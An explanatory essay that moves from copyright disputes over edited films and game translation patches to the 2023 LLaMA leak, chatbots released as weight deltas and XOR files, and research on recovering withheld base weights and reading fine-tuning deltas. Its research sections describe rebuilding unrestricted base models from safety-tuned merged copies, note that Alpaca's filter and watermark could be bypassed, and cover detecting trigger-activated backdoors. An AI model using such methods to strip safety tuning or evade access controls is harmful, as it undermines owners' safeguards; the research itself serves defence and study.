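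Matsch also ruled that the edited films were not derivative works, because deleting scenes adds nothing new. CleanFlicks and Family Flix had therefore not infringed the studios' right to make adaptations, but they had infringed the right to make copies, and all four companies in the case had infringed the right to distribute them. Congress also considered edited discs illegal, but for a different reason, since the House Judiciary Committee had described them as "fixed derivative copies".

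ClearPlay and CleanFlicks could thus remove the same swear word from a film for a customer who owned the DVD, yet only ClearPlay's method was lawful. The studios had sold a disc and disliked the cuts in both cases, but they could stop only CleanFlicks, because the law protected them against extra copies and let viewers choose what to skip.

VidAngel, a later service, tried to combine ClearPlay's legal position with the convenience of streaming. It bought several discs of each film and stored them in a vault. For each title it decrypted one disc and copied the film to a computer, then divided this master file into segments and tagged them under more than 80 categories of objectionable content. A customer "bought" a disc for $20, chose what to filter and watched a stream made from the tagged segments. The customer could sell the disc back after one night for $19, or $18 for high definition.

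VidAngel had mailed only four discs to customers by the time of the appeal. Customers sold back 99.6% of their purchases, on average within five hours, and the company resold each disc about 16 times in the first four weeks. Some early customers asked VidAngel to remove a *Star Wars* character from unrelated films, which let them watch the whole film for about a dollar. Later, for a while, customers could meet the filtering requirement by removing only the credits.

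The studios sued in 2016. VidAngel argued that each stream ultimately came from a lawfully purchased disc and was therefore "from an authorized copy". In August 2017 the Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld a preliminary injunction. Judge Hurwitz (2017) wrote in *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. VidAngel, Inc.* that the stream itself has to come from the authorized copy, and VidAngel's came from the master file. Nearly all pirated films can be traced to a legitimate disc, so on VidAngel's reading a pirate could have escaped liability by buying one disc and cutting the credits.

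VidAngel's own customer survey undermined its fair use defence. The company stressed that 51% of its users would not have watched their films without filters, but the court noted that the other 49% would have, which made the service a cheap substitute for ordinary rentals. VidAngel had also broken a separate law against bypassing the technical locks on discs. Buying a DVD gives a person permission to watch it on a licensed player, but not to decrypt it.

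VidAngel lost again in 2019, this time after arguing that its streams were private showings because its customers owned the discs. The court found that ownership didn't matter when the streams came from a master copy on a server, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises Inc v VidAngel Inc* (2019). VidAngel didn't need that copy to filter streams, since ClearPlay already sold filters for films that customers watched through Google Play. But ClearPlay's customers had to pay for the film as well as the filter, which made it hard to match VidAngel's price.

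### Translation patches for games

Fans who translate Japanese video games usually distribute a patch, a small file of changes that a program applies to a copy of the game. Players have to find the game themselves. Many fans believe this makes the practice legal, because the patch contains only new material and the player is responsible for the rest.

A cartridge game is one long sequence of bytes, which someone can copy to a computer as a single file called a ROM. A patch lists changes to make to that file. In the simple and common IPS format, each entry gives a starting position, a length and the replacement bytes. To change a Japanese menu item to "ITEMS", the patch might give position 128,000, length 5 and the codes for the five letters. English dialogue often takes up more room than Japanese, so translators may have to move text elsewhere in the file and update the addresses where the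 game looks for it.

An IPS patch doesn't contain the bytes it overwrites, so nobody can recover the Japanese game from the patch and the English version alone. A UPS patch records which bits differ between the old and new versions, so applying it a second time restores the original. A full weight difference is also reversible, because it can be subtracted as well as added.

The best-known example is probably *Mother 3*, a Nintendo game that came out only in Japan, in 2006. About a dozen fans led by Clyde Mandelin, a professional game translator, translated 1,000 pages of dialogue and released an English patch in October 2008. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in the first week. Some had no doubt copied their own cartridges, but the patch worked just as well with a ROM from a pirate site.

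No court seems to have ruled on a translation patch. Publishers rarely object, probably because they seldom plan to sell the game in the translators' language and so lose little. When they do object, a letter is usually enough. In 1999 the Japanese company ASCII wrote to a group called KanjiHack, which was translating a program for making games and had linked to an illegal download of the whole program. The group closed at once. Square Enix sent a similar demand in 2014 over a translation of *Final Fantasy Type-0*, soon after announcing a new edition of the game. The translator took down every page about the project, though the pages returned some months later.

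Other companies have bought or licensed the fans' work. XSEED Games paid for a fan translation of *Ys: The Oath in Felghana* in 2010, and NIS America licensed two from the group Geofront in 2021. None of these disputes or deals came before a judge.

The decisions about subtitles and *Duke Nukem* suggest that the fans' main argument is weak. A translation patch may leave out every byte of the original program, but it contains the game's dialogue in another language. Archy's subtitles also left out the film. Translation is the first example in the American definition of a derivative work, and Micro Star lost even though it had distributed none of FormGen's art. A patch that only made a character run faster would have a better chance, because it would contain little or nothing of the game's story.

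Whether the player ends up with a permanent altered copy probably matters less here, because the patch is itself a permanent file that contains the translated script, and the translator has distributed it. Most people save the patched game as a new file. Some emulators, programs that run console games on a computer, can instead apply the patch in memory each time the game starts and leave the original file unchanged, much as the Game Genie did.

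Even if every player owned the cartridge, that would not necessarily help the translator. The Family Movie Act requires an authorized copy, but it protects only leaving out parts of films. Congress has passed no similar law for people who add a translation to a game. Owning a lawful copy could still help the players, since Farris took into account that Game Genie users had paid for their games. Players who download the ROM from a pirate site cannot make that argument.

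In the United States, that leaves fair use as the translator's best defence. Most fan translators charge nothing, unlike Micro Star, and a patch may increase sales of imported cartridges. But a story-based game is a creative work, and a complete translation uses all of its dialogue. Courts have also treated unserved markets differently. Nintendo's lack of plans to sell altered games helped Galoob, while Kozinski held that FormGen could choose not to enter a market and still keep others out. A free patch for a game its publisher abandoned decades ago would probably have the best chance, and a patch released just before an official translation would have a much worse one.

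## The LLaMA weight differences of 2023

In the spring of 2023, several AI groups released chatbots as deltas from LLaMA, much as fans release game translations as patches. Meta offered LLaMA only to researchers it had approved, but the model had leaked before the first of these chatbots appeared, so people could get it without asking Meta.

### Meta's release and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence allowed only noncommercial use, and the company would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Approved researchers received the weights as ordinary files that they could run, retrain or copy on their own machines.

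On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of it from one another's computers rather than from a single website, so no single company can remove the files. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. Meta did not explain how the files leaked. Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI, said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Boughedda reported for Investing.com that a Meta spokesperson had told Vice the company aimed to share its models with researchers.

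The leaked model had only learned to continue whatever text it was shown, so it was not a chatbot. The Verge compared it to an apartment block with power and plumbing but no doors or furniture. Developers could turn it into a chatbot themselves. The 13-billion-weight version ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour.

Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Meta responded with takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to GitHub on 20 March, a contractor accused a project called llama-dl of hosting LLaMA or helping people download it, and asked GitHub to cut off the project. Other users had made hundreds of copies of llama-dl. The contractor had looked at some and believed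 that most or all of them infringed too, so GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories.

On 6 June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. In the letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they called the protections around the release "seemingly minimal" and asked how many researchers Meta had approved. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, which lets people use a model over the internet while it stays on its owner's machines, though by then the weights had leaked and this could only have protected later models.

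### Why developers published differences

Researchers at Stanford University presented a chatbot called Alpaca on 13 March, ten days after the leak. They had fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100, according to *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times.

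The group published its examples and training method immediately but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. On its project page, Stanford made their release conditional on permission from LLaMA's creators. The group released a weight difference on 13 April, according to the hosting service Featherless' *tatsu-lab/alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023). It is unclear whether Meta had replied by then. Publishing only the difference let the researchers share their work without distributing LLaMA, so they had less need of an answer.

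The month's delay probably didn't keep Alpaca from many people who already had LLaMA, because they could train their own version on the published examples for under $100. But the delay did keep the Stanford group within Meta's terms.

The researchers had more control over their public demo, which ran on their own equipment with a content filter and a hidden watermark in its answers. They later shut it down because of the hosting costs and the filter's weaknesses, but they could not stop people from using a published weight difference. Taori and colleagues acknowledged in advance that users could bypass the filter and the watermark once they had the weights.

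LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the group fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Training took one day on eight A100s, or 192 chip-hours, and cost around $300. LMSYS put the original training of LLaMA 13B at 135,000 chip-hours, about 700 times as many. Nearly all the computing behind Vicuna had therefore gone into the LLaMA base weights, which LMSYS left out of its release.

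The Vicuna delta came out on 3 April, according to Featherless' *lmsys/vicuna-13b-delta-v0* (2023). In its version notes, LMSYS explained that it had released a delta "to comply with the LLaMA model license".

CarperAI, a research team with backing from the company Stability AI, released StableVicuna on 28 April, a date that comes from The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce*. The team had trained Vicuna further with reinforcement learning, rewarding the kinds of answers that people had preferred in earlier comparisons. Although the new model started from Vicuna, CarperAI published it as a difference from LLaMA. If L, V and S are the values of one weight in LLaMA, Vicuna and StableVicuna, then

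S − L = (V − L) + (S − V)

The file thus held the results of both groups' training, and users could build StableVicuna from LLaMA without building Vicuna first. Stability AI told them to apply to Meta for LLaMA separately.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, published LLaMA fine-tunes as differences too, and enclosed a copy of Meta's licence.

### Building Vicuna at home

A Vicuna user first had to get the LLaMA weights and convert them from Meta's format to Hugging Face's. The user then ran a short program from LMSYS that downloaded the delta, added it to the LLaMA weights and saved the result.

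Applying the delta to LLaMA 13B took about 13 billion simple additions. At two bytes per weight, the model and its delta each take up about 26 GB, and LMSYS warned that the conversion needed around 60 GB of memory, far more than most home computers have. The 7-billion-weight version needed about 30 GB. For people with less memory, an option that split the files and used the disk as temporary storage kept the requirement below 16 GB.

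The software versions also had to match. LMSYS released version 1.1 of Vicuna on 12 April with a new way of marking the end of an answer. This version worked only with newer releases of LMSYS's program, and the original worked only with older ones. Sometimes the result lacked a small settings file, which the user had to copy over by hand.

The user ended up with a merged model, which was as easy to share as any other file. The procedure did not depend on Meta's approval. The program needed only a folder containing the correct LLaMA weights, so a leaked copy worked as well as an official one.

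### OpenAssistant's XOR files

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build a free chatbot, also fine-tuned LLaMA and concluded that Meta's licence ruled out distributing the result directly. Instead of subtracting one set of weights from the other, it compared the two sets of files bit by bit with an operation called XOR, short for "exclusive or". XOR gives 0 where two bits are the same and 1 where they differ. Four bits are enough to show how it works:

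| | Bits |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1011 |
| OpenAssistant's model | 1101 |
| Published XOR file | 0110 |

LLaMA's 1011 and OpenAssistant's 1101 differ in the two middle bits, so the XOR file contains 0110, with a 1 in each place where they differ. A user who applies 0110 to 1011 flips the middle bits and gets OpenAssistant's 1101. Applying 0110 again flips them back to LLaMA's 1011. UPS game patches are reversible for the same reason.

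Unlike subtraction, XOR involves no rounding, so it reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, but only if the user's copy of LLaMA is also exact. If that copy has 1010 where OpenAssistant's had 1011, the result is 1100 instead of 1101. With an ordinary weight difference, a base weight that is off by 0.0001 produces a tuned weight that is off by 0.0001, which hardly matters. With XOR, the damage depends on which bit is wrong. Some of the bits in a stored weight set its sign or scale, so one wrong bit can turn a tiny number into a huge one.

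OpenAssistant's instructions were therefore strict, with eight steps and exact versions specified for several programs. The volunteers had tested the process only on Linux, and some users reported that it failed on Windows. At three points users had to calculate checksums, short codes that almost certainly change if any bit in a file changes, and compare them with a published list. One user, vgoklani, wrote in *What exactly does xor_codec.py do?* that they had read the program that applied the XOR but still couldn't follow what OpenAssistant was trying to do.

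A second LLaMA chatbot followed in this form on 28 April, the same day as StableVicuna, according to OpenAssistant's *oasst-sft-7-llama-30b-xor* (2023). The project had also fine-tuned Pythia, an openly licensed family of models, and The Decoder reported that these versions were already available and that companies could use them commercially. OpenAssistant needed the XOR procedure only because it chose to use LLaMA as well, presumably for its quality.

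### Where users could get LLaMA

Developers who published weight differences told users to apply to Meta, but some also mentioned other sources. The plainest example is MiniGPT-4, which answers questions about pictures and needed Vicuna to produce its answers. Its developers, the research group Vision-CAIR, opened their GitHub repository on 15 April 2023. More than 25,000 users had starred the repository by 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects.

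In their guide *How to Prepare Vicuna Weight*, the MiniGPT-4 developers wrote that they could not distribute LLaMA "Due to LLAMA's rules". They told readers to get it by following Hugging Face's instructions "or from the Internet". They gave no link, but the weights had leaked six weeks earlier and were easy to find.

OpenAssistant linked to a version of LLaMA that another user had uploaded to Hugging Face, for people who had no copy and could not obtain one. The project offered no support for this route, but some users had reported success with it. It also took less work than starting from Meta's official files, because the upload was already in the right format and users could skip the first six of the eight steps.

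Other copies of LLaMA were also on Hugging Face, so Meta's takedown requests had evidently not removed every copy. In a discussion of how to assemble StableVicuna, one user described combining the delta with LLaMA weights from an account called decapoda-research, which took about 70 GB of memory. People could get both parts from the same website, as they could with the raws and scripts on MangaHelpers.

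### Merged copies from third parties

Many users didn't want to combine the weights themselves. In *How to combine weights?*, joaomoreno asked where to find StableVicuna's program for joining the files, then asked, "why don't they provide directly the full weight???" A reply pointed to the instructions and linked to a complete copy. Another user who had run into an error decided to try the complete copy instead.

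The link led to an account called TheBloke, which specialized in converting other people's models into convenient formats. TheBloke (2023) uploaded the merged model as *stable-vicuna-13B-HF* on 28 April, the day StableVicuna came out. So CarperAI's decision to leave LLaMA out of its release kept the complete model off Hugging Face for less than a day.

The same thing happened with Vicuna. In *Can you provide the merged version(with llama version)*, liyang31163150 asked LMSYS for a merged version. Somebody answered that the group couldn't provide one "due to license issues" and linked to another merged copy from TheBloke. The LMSYS developer lmzheng then closed the discussion but left the link up.

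On another occasion, LMSYS seems to have encouraged such copies. In *New weights of Vicuna (v1.1) are available. Could you update the weights?*, lmzheng asked somebody who was hosting a ready-to-run Vicuna to replace it with the improved version. The request was reasonable in terms of quality, since people were judging Vicuna by an outdated copy, but it meant that a developer who published deltas because of Meta's licence was asking a third party to distribute a new model containing LLaMA.

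Merged copies sometimes omitted Meta's terms. One merged copy of Vicuna was labelled Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. The uploader had reproduced a model card that apparently came from LMSYS, and may have copied the licence with it. LMSYS used Apache 2.0 for its code but had announced the model as noncommercial. A second merged copy, also with a card in LMSYS's words, named the same licence. LMSYS could choose the terms for its own work, but a merged file consists mostly of Meta's work, and only Meta could have allowed commercial use of that part. A company that found one of these copies would have had no warning that the original terms forbade commercial use.

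The XOR format did not prevent merging either. The user MetaIX produced a compressed, ready-to-run version of OpenAssistant's LLaMA chatbot, which PromptLayer's *OpenAssistant-Llama-30b-4bit* describes as suitable for both CPUs and GPUs. Once one person had completed the eight steps, everyone else could download the result.

### Download counts

Hugging Face shows how often users downloaded a model in the past month, but no figures survive from the spring of 2023, when they would be most useful. StableVicuna allows the closest comparison because it was available both as a delta and as a merged copy. The delta had 950 downloads in a month in late 2024, according to CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, and the merged copy had 1,216 in a month in the spring of 2025, according to TheBloke's *StableVicuna-13B*. The months differ, so the gap may not mean much, but at least half of the downloads seem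 to have been of the merged copy, which users could get without applying to Meta. Some of the people who downloaded the delta must have used a leaked LLaMA.

Older differences had fewer users by then. In April 2025, the original Vicuna delta from LMSYS had 179 downloads in a month and the Alpaca difference from Stanford had 157. Some of these downloads may not have come from people rebuilding a chatbot. A full weight difference has the same layout as a model, so software can load it as one, although it would produce nonsense without LLaMA. Featherless lists both files among its text-generation models.

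A later version of Vicuna, which LMSYS released as complete weights, was downloaded 77,794 times in one month in the summer of 2026. Convenience must be part of the reason, but this version is also newer and has a different base model, so the figure doesn't show how many users the delta format had deterred.

### Complying with the licence and limiting access

There is a good case that the developers behaved properly. Meta had let researchers use LLaMA on the understanding that they would not pass it on, and those who published only weight differences kept to that. They also had reason to be careful because GitHub had taken down hundreds of repositories at once at Meta's request. Stella Biderman, who directed the nonprofit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring the terms of such releases would make it harder for people to release things in future. A university group that hoped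 to get Meta's next model had more reason to follow the licence than an anonymous uploader did.

The differences also added no new copies of LLaMA to those already circulating. If the leak had been contained, only people with Meta's approval could have run Vicuna, so the delta would have restricted access. But the developers had no control over how widely available LLaMA was.

However, the practice failed almost immediately as a limit on access. Merged copies appeared within hours or days, and they were easier to use than the official releases. The memory requirements and conversion errors probably discouraged some casual users, but they caused just as much trouble for researchers Meta had approved. Anyone who gave up on applying the delta could use an unofficial complete copy instead, so the difficulty may have increased demand for unauthorized copies.

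The weight differences may even have made the leaked LLaMA more attractive. On its own, the model was hard to use, and most people wanted a chatbot. Vicuna's delta turned it into one, much as a translation script let someone with raws make a scanlation. This effect is hard to separate from that of the published training methods, which let people with LLaMA build their own chatbots for a few hundred dollars.

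Meta seems to have tolerated the weight differences and often the merged models too. Its notice to GitHub concerned LLaMA itself, and TheBloke's complete StableVicuna was still on Hugging Face two years after the upload. The company may have thought it pointless to chase every derivative, or it may have welcomed the attention. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success.

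### The return to complete models

LMSYS stopped relying on deltas on 22 June 2023, when it released version 1.3 of Vicuna. The release notes list the change as "Provide merged weights directly instead of delta weights", without giving a reason. Vicuna was still based on the first LLaMA, which had a noncommercial licence. Llama 2's new licence cannot have permitted the June release, because Meta did not release Llama 2 until 18 July.

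LMSYS may have had Meta's consent, or it may have decided that the deltas no longer served a purpose when users kept asking for merged models and others kept supplying them. The group extended the change to older weights. In a later copy of the notes, LMSYS linked version 1.1 to complete models and kept the delta instructions only for the original release.

In the summer of 2023, Llama 2's licence made it possible for developers to comply with Meta's terms without leaving out the base weights. It let them distribute the weights, including modified versions, subject to conditions. A later Llama licence from Meta likewise grants the right to "use, reproduce, distribute, copy, create derivative works of" its models. On 1 August, LMSYS released Vicuna 1.5, which uses Llama 2 as its base, under the new licence.

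In 2026, developers usually publish Llama derivatives as complete models or as LoRA adapters. They choose adapters mainly to save storage and download time. A user can run Vicuna 1.5 with one command, which downloads all the weights from Hugging Face.

The old weight differences are still online. CarperAI's StableVicuna delta, which works only with the first LLaMA, had 938 downloads in a month as late as June 2026. European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna*, an entry last updated in September 2025, describes the first LLaMA's weights as not openly available, though a leaked version is "in wide circulation". Many people who rebuild StableVicuna today therefore probably use a copy of LLaMA that came from the leak.

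## Recovering a withheld base, and moving a delta to another one

LLaMA had leaked before anyone published a delta for it, so that case doesn't show how well withholding works when a base stays private. People without the base might still reconstruct it from models built on it, or use the delta with a different model. Researchers have done both under certain conditions.

### Rebuilding a base from merged models

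Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, reconstructed base models from models with LoRA adapters merged into them. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, used only the weights of several such merged models, without training data or running the models. They were worried about safety because a company may publish only the version of a model that it has fine-tuned to behave well, assuming that nobody can recover the original, unrestricted model.

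One merged matrix is not enough to recover the base matrix W, but several narrow down what W can be. Each equals W + Mᵢ, where W is the same for all of them and Mᵢ is the low-rank change from one adapter.

A simpler case shows why this helps. Suppose three people copy the same table and each changes one cell, all in different places. For every cell, at least two copies still agree, and those two have the original number. LoRA can change every cell, so comparing the copies cell by cell may not reveal the original, but each change has low rank and can be described with far fewer numbers than the full matrix. A rank-64 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries. A wrong guess at W will almost never leave a low-rank difference for every copy at once, so with enough copies, essentially only the true W fits.

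Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on ViT, which classifies images, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates them, and the language model Mistral-7B. They reported errors on a logarithmic scale, which correspond roughly to these typical errors per weight:

| Model | Adapter rank | Merged copies used | Error of a fine-tuned copy | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 16 | 5 | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
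| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | 0.0003 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on conversations | 64 | 12 | 0.00005 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on preferences | 64 | 8 | 0.00001 | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical, images from the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009 against the original's, while images from the fine-tuned copies scored 0.514. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of consumer graphics cards.

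All three bases were already public, so the researchers could check their results. They knew of no company that had released several LoRA-tuned versions of a language model while withholding its base, so the paper was a warning about what companies might do in the future. The researchers made their own Mistral copies by training on different random samples of the same data.

The Stable Diffusion experiment used adapters that users had posted on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These adapters alone could not have revealed the base, because the method works on sums such as W + M and an adapter supplies only M. Someone first has to merge each adapter with a copy of Stable Diffusion.

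Recovery gets harder as the rank rises. With five copies of ViT, the typical error was tiny at rank 16 but about 0.004 at rank 32, hardly better than using a fine-tuned copy unchanged. The method also worked on six Stable Diffusion copies with ranks from 8 to 100, though less precisely, and the researchers could detect a model built on version 1.4 among those built on 1.5. They left full fine-tuning as an open problem, since its changes to a matrix may not have low rank.

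Releasing a merged model also reveals part of its base without any attack. Adapters often change only some of the matrices, and merging leaves the others unchanged. The Llama 2 adapter in PyTorch's tutorial changes 64 matrices, which hold about 1.07 billion of the model's 6.74 billion weights. A merged copy would contain the other 84% of the base weights unaltered.

### Defences against recovery

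Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) proposed one for companies that install a base on customers' devices. Before installation, LoREnc removes the strongest low-rank part of each protected matrix and puts it into the authorized adapters. It keeps some of the adapters' numbers in the device's secure hardware. Stable Diffusion and GPT-2 worked as before with those numbers, but without them Stable Diffusion produced shapeless images and GPT-2 repeated the same few characters. The method added less than 1% to the computation.

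Spectral DeTuning failed to recover the protected weights, even with many adapters. The defence was weaker against fine-tuning the damaged model to repair it. Stable Diffusion's score for matching pictures to their captions had fallen from 0.267 to 0.118, and training on 100,000 examples raised it to 0.231. That recovers about three quarters of the lost score, though Ahn and colleagues call the result far below the original. They claim practical resistance to such attacks rather than cryptographic guarantees, and they don't consider what happens if a key leaks.

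LoREnc's adapters deliberately contain part of the base, so their owner has to guard them too. Someone who publishes ordinary adapters and keeps the base on a server doesn't need LoREnc, because the attack requires merged weights. Their main risk is a leak. Anyone who obtained even one merged model could subtract the public adapter from it and recover the base.

### What an adapter file discloses

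A LoRA file reveals some of the base's design. Its labels usually show which layers the developer changed, and the dimensions of B and A give the height and width of each modified matrix. If the adapter covers every layer, a reader can count the layers and estimate the base's size fairly well.

The weights can also carry traces of the training data. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) describes programs that predict features of the celebrity in an image adapter's training images from the adapter's weights. Other programs estimate how many different images the adapter was trained on. The paper calls this a privacy leak because developers may not want to reveal the size of their dataset, and because the number can help with further attacks on the data.

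In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) did this kind of reading more systematically, without running the base. The same adapter can be stored as endlessly many different pairs of A and B. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves BA unchanged. Their program therefore converts each adapter to a standard form before trying to interpret it.

Given two adapters, only one of which was trained on data with a certain attribute, the program ranked them correctly about 90% of the time for celebrity faces, 74% for birds and 61% for emotions in text, where guessing would give 50%. It was much better at judging quality. For adapters to Llama-3.2-3B, it predicted scores on a test of school science questions to within about 0.3 percentage points on average.

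In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) used a sample from a collection of 64,974 adapters, each trained to reproduce one synthetic face. From labels for features such as baldness, they calculated which way the weights shift when a face has that feature. Moving another adapter's weights in the baldness direction made the pictured person's hairline recede until the head was bald, while the rest of the face stayed much the same. The direction for eyeglasses also worked well, but the one for "oval face" barely had an effect. The collection contains only 9,256 distinct identities, and versions of one face could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have made the task easier.

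These programs learned from many labelled adapters for a single known base. An outsider who obtains one adapter for a secret base has no such collection, though an owner who publishes thousands of adapters might provide it.

None of this work recovers the base's weights from an ordinary adapter. Training fits A and B to W, so they may carry a faint trace of it, but they seem to hold little of what the model can do. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) examined rank-8 adapters on 18 models. Most of the improvement came from adding one vector per matrix that was the same for every input. Switching the adapter on only while the model read the question kept 83% of the gain, compared with 12% when it was on only for the answer. A vector that never changes can hardly contain a skill such as answering science questions, so the base presumably had the skill already. However,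 on ordinary tasks the rest of the adapter could also produce most of the gain without these vectors.

### Reading a delta with the base at hand

People who have both the base and the delta can learn much more, because they can run the model with and without the change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of the base and finetuned models, which are the lists of numbers that pass between their layers. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, feeds both models 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the finetuning. It then averages the difference in activations at the first few words and looks up which words the model associates with that average.

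One of the tested models had learned to prefer cats by training only on sequences of numbers. For that model, the lens produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained to give risky financial advice, it produced "stocks", "options" and "investments". Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, an AI agent with access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at naming specific details.

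The 33 test models were all narrowly trained, which makes the traces unusually strong. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, but sometimes kept the model from learning its task properly. A developer could probably hide a delta's purpose to some extent.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an additional adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They first made thousands of small deltas, each of which made a model bring up a secret topic, such as American basketball, when the user's message contained a certain code. On 100 deltas not used to train the additional adapter, the descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on the models' answers to 20 ordinary questions. But an adapter trained for this task was essentially useless for summarizing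 news that a model had learned, and vice versa.

A more recent paper, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), uses activation differences to search for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It estimates how a change in one layer would carry through to the end of the model, since the change may be hard to interpret where it first appears.

Outsiders cannot use any of these methods if the owner withholds the base and gives nobody access to its activations. They can still inspect the adapter's weights, or query the finished model if the owner offers it as a service. Withholding a base therefore makes it harder for others to check a delta for hidden behaviour, which matters most when they do not trust the delta's maker.

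### Why a delta normally fits one base

The simplest obstacle to using a delta on another base is its shape. An adapter for matrices with 4,096 columns can't be added to matrices with 3,072. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of Stable Diffusion XL, whose adapters don't work directly on SSD-1B, a smaller model derived from it.

Matching shapes are not enough for a delta to work on another base either, because two models that start from different random numbers arrange what they learn differently. The 200th number in a list might matter for verb endings in one model and for something unrelated in the other, so a useful change to the first would be noise in the second.

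*Unmerge* (2026) shows how much damage a mismatched base can do. Its method makes an image classifier forget some of what it has learned, starting from the difference between the fine-tuned model and its base. When the researchers instead subtracted a separately trained version of the same network, the results were "catastrophic" in every variant, because the difference then included the whole gap between two unrelated trainings, which swamped the effect of the fine-tuning. They therefore published the exact base file and its checksum, much as OpenAssistant did with its XOR files.

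### Adding a delta to a related model

Separately trained models don't share an arrangement, but successive versions of one model may. Meta had published both Llama 2 and a version fine-tuned for chat. *Chat Vector* (2023) used the full weight difference between the two, adding it to a Llama 2 that had been trained further in a language other than English. The resulting model could follow instructions in that language without the usual fine-tuning for chat.

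Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, measured how much survives such a move. They took the difference between Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.0 8B and its base, and added it to the base of Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares the points it added to test scores on each:

| Test | On Llama 3.0, its own base | On Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
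| Following instructions (IFEval) | +42.1 | +46.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | +25.5 | +23.2 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | +11.5 | +10.6 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | +9.2 | +10.7 |
| School science (ARC Challenge) | +2.7 | +3.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −1.8 | −1.7 |

At least 90% of each gain carried over, as did the small loss in general knowledge, so the delta had nearly the same effect on both models. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 still scored much higher on competition maths, 50.3% against 29.9%, presumably because Meta had improved its fine-tuning in the meantime.

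Deltas made by other people can also be transferred to another model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the older instruction model on Turkish and added the resulting delta to the newer one. The newer model's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same score as the fine-tuned older model. The same procedure didn't help with Sinhala, which the newer model already handled better.

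The approach still worked at 70 billion weights. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, a study by Meta researchers, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) added the fine-tuning delta from Llama 3 to the Llama 3.1 base and reached about 95% of the official model's average performance. That figure somewhat overstates the delta's contribution, because the base already performed well on some tests. On general knowledge, it scored 78.5% without the delta, compared with 83.4% for the official model. On a test of using software tools, the delta raised the score from 13.3% to 82.9%, closing about nine tenths of the gap between the base and the official model, which scored 90.0%. On competition maths, it closed about two thirds of the gap.

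Lin and colleagues concluded that a transfer works best between nearby models, where models on the straight line between their weights also perform well. They treated snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B, as separate versions. The finished base scored 65.5% on school maths. Adding a difference made from the snapshot at the end of the first of two training stages raised this to 70.3%, but adding one made from a snapshot about a third of the way through that stage cut it to 19.6%. The early snapshot was too far from the finished base, even though all the snapshots had the same shape and a common history.

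A public model closely related to the withheld base is probably the biggest weakness for someone who publishes only a delta. If a company has released one version of a model and publishes deltas for an improved version that it keeps private, outsiders only have to add those deltas to the public version to try them. A result from Lin and colleagues suggests this could work well. When they added the newer Llama 3.1 difference to the older Llama 3.0 base, its school maths score rose from 55.6% to 82.8%, slightly above Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.0. The private base would stay secret, but outsiders would get much of the benefit its owner had meant to reserve for people with access.

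### Converting an adapter for a different model

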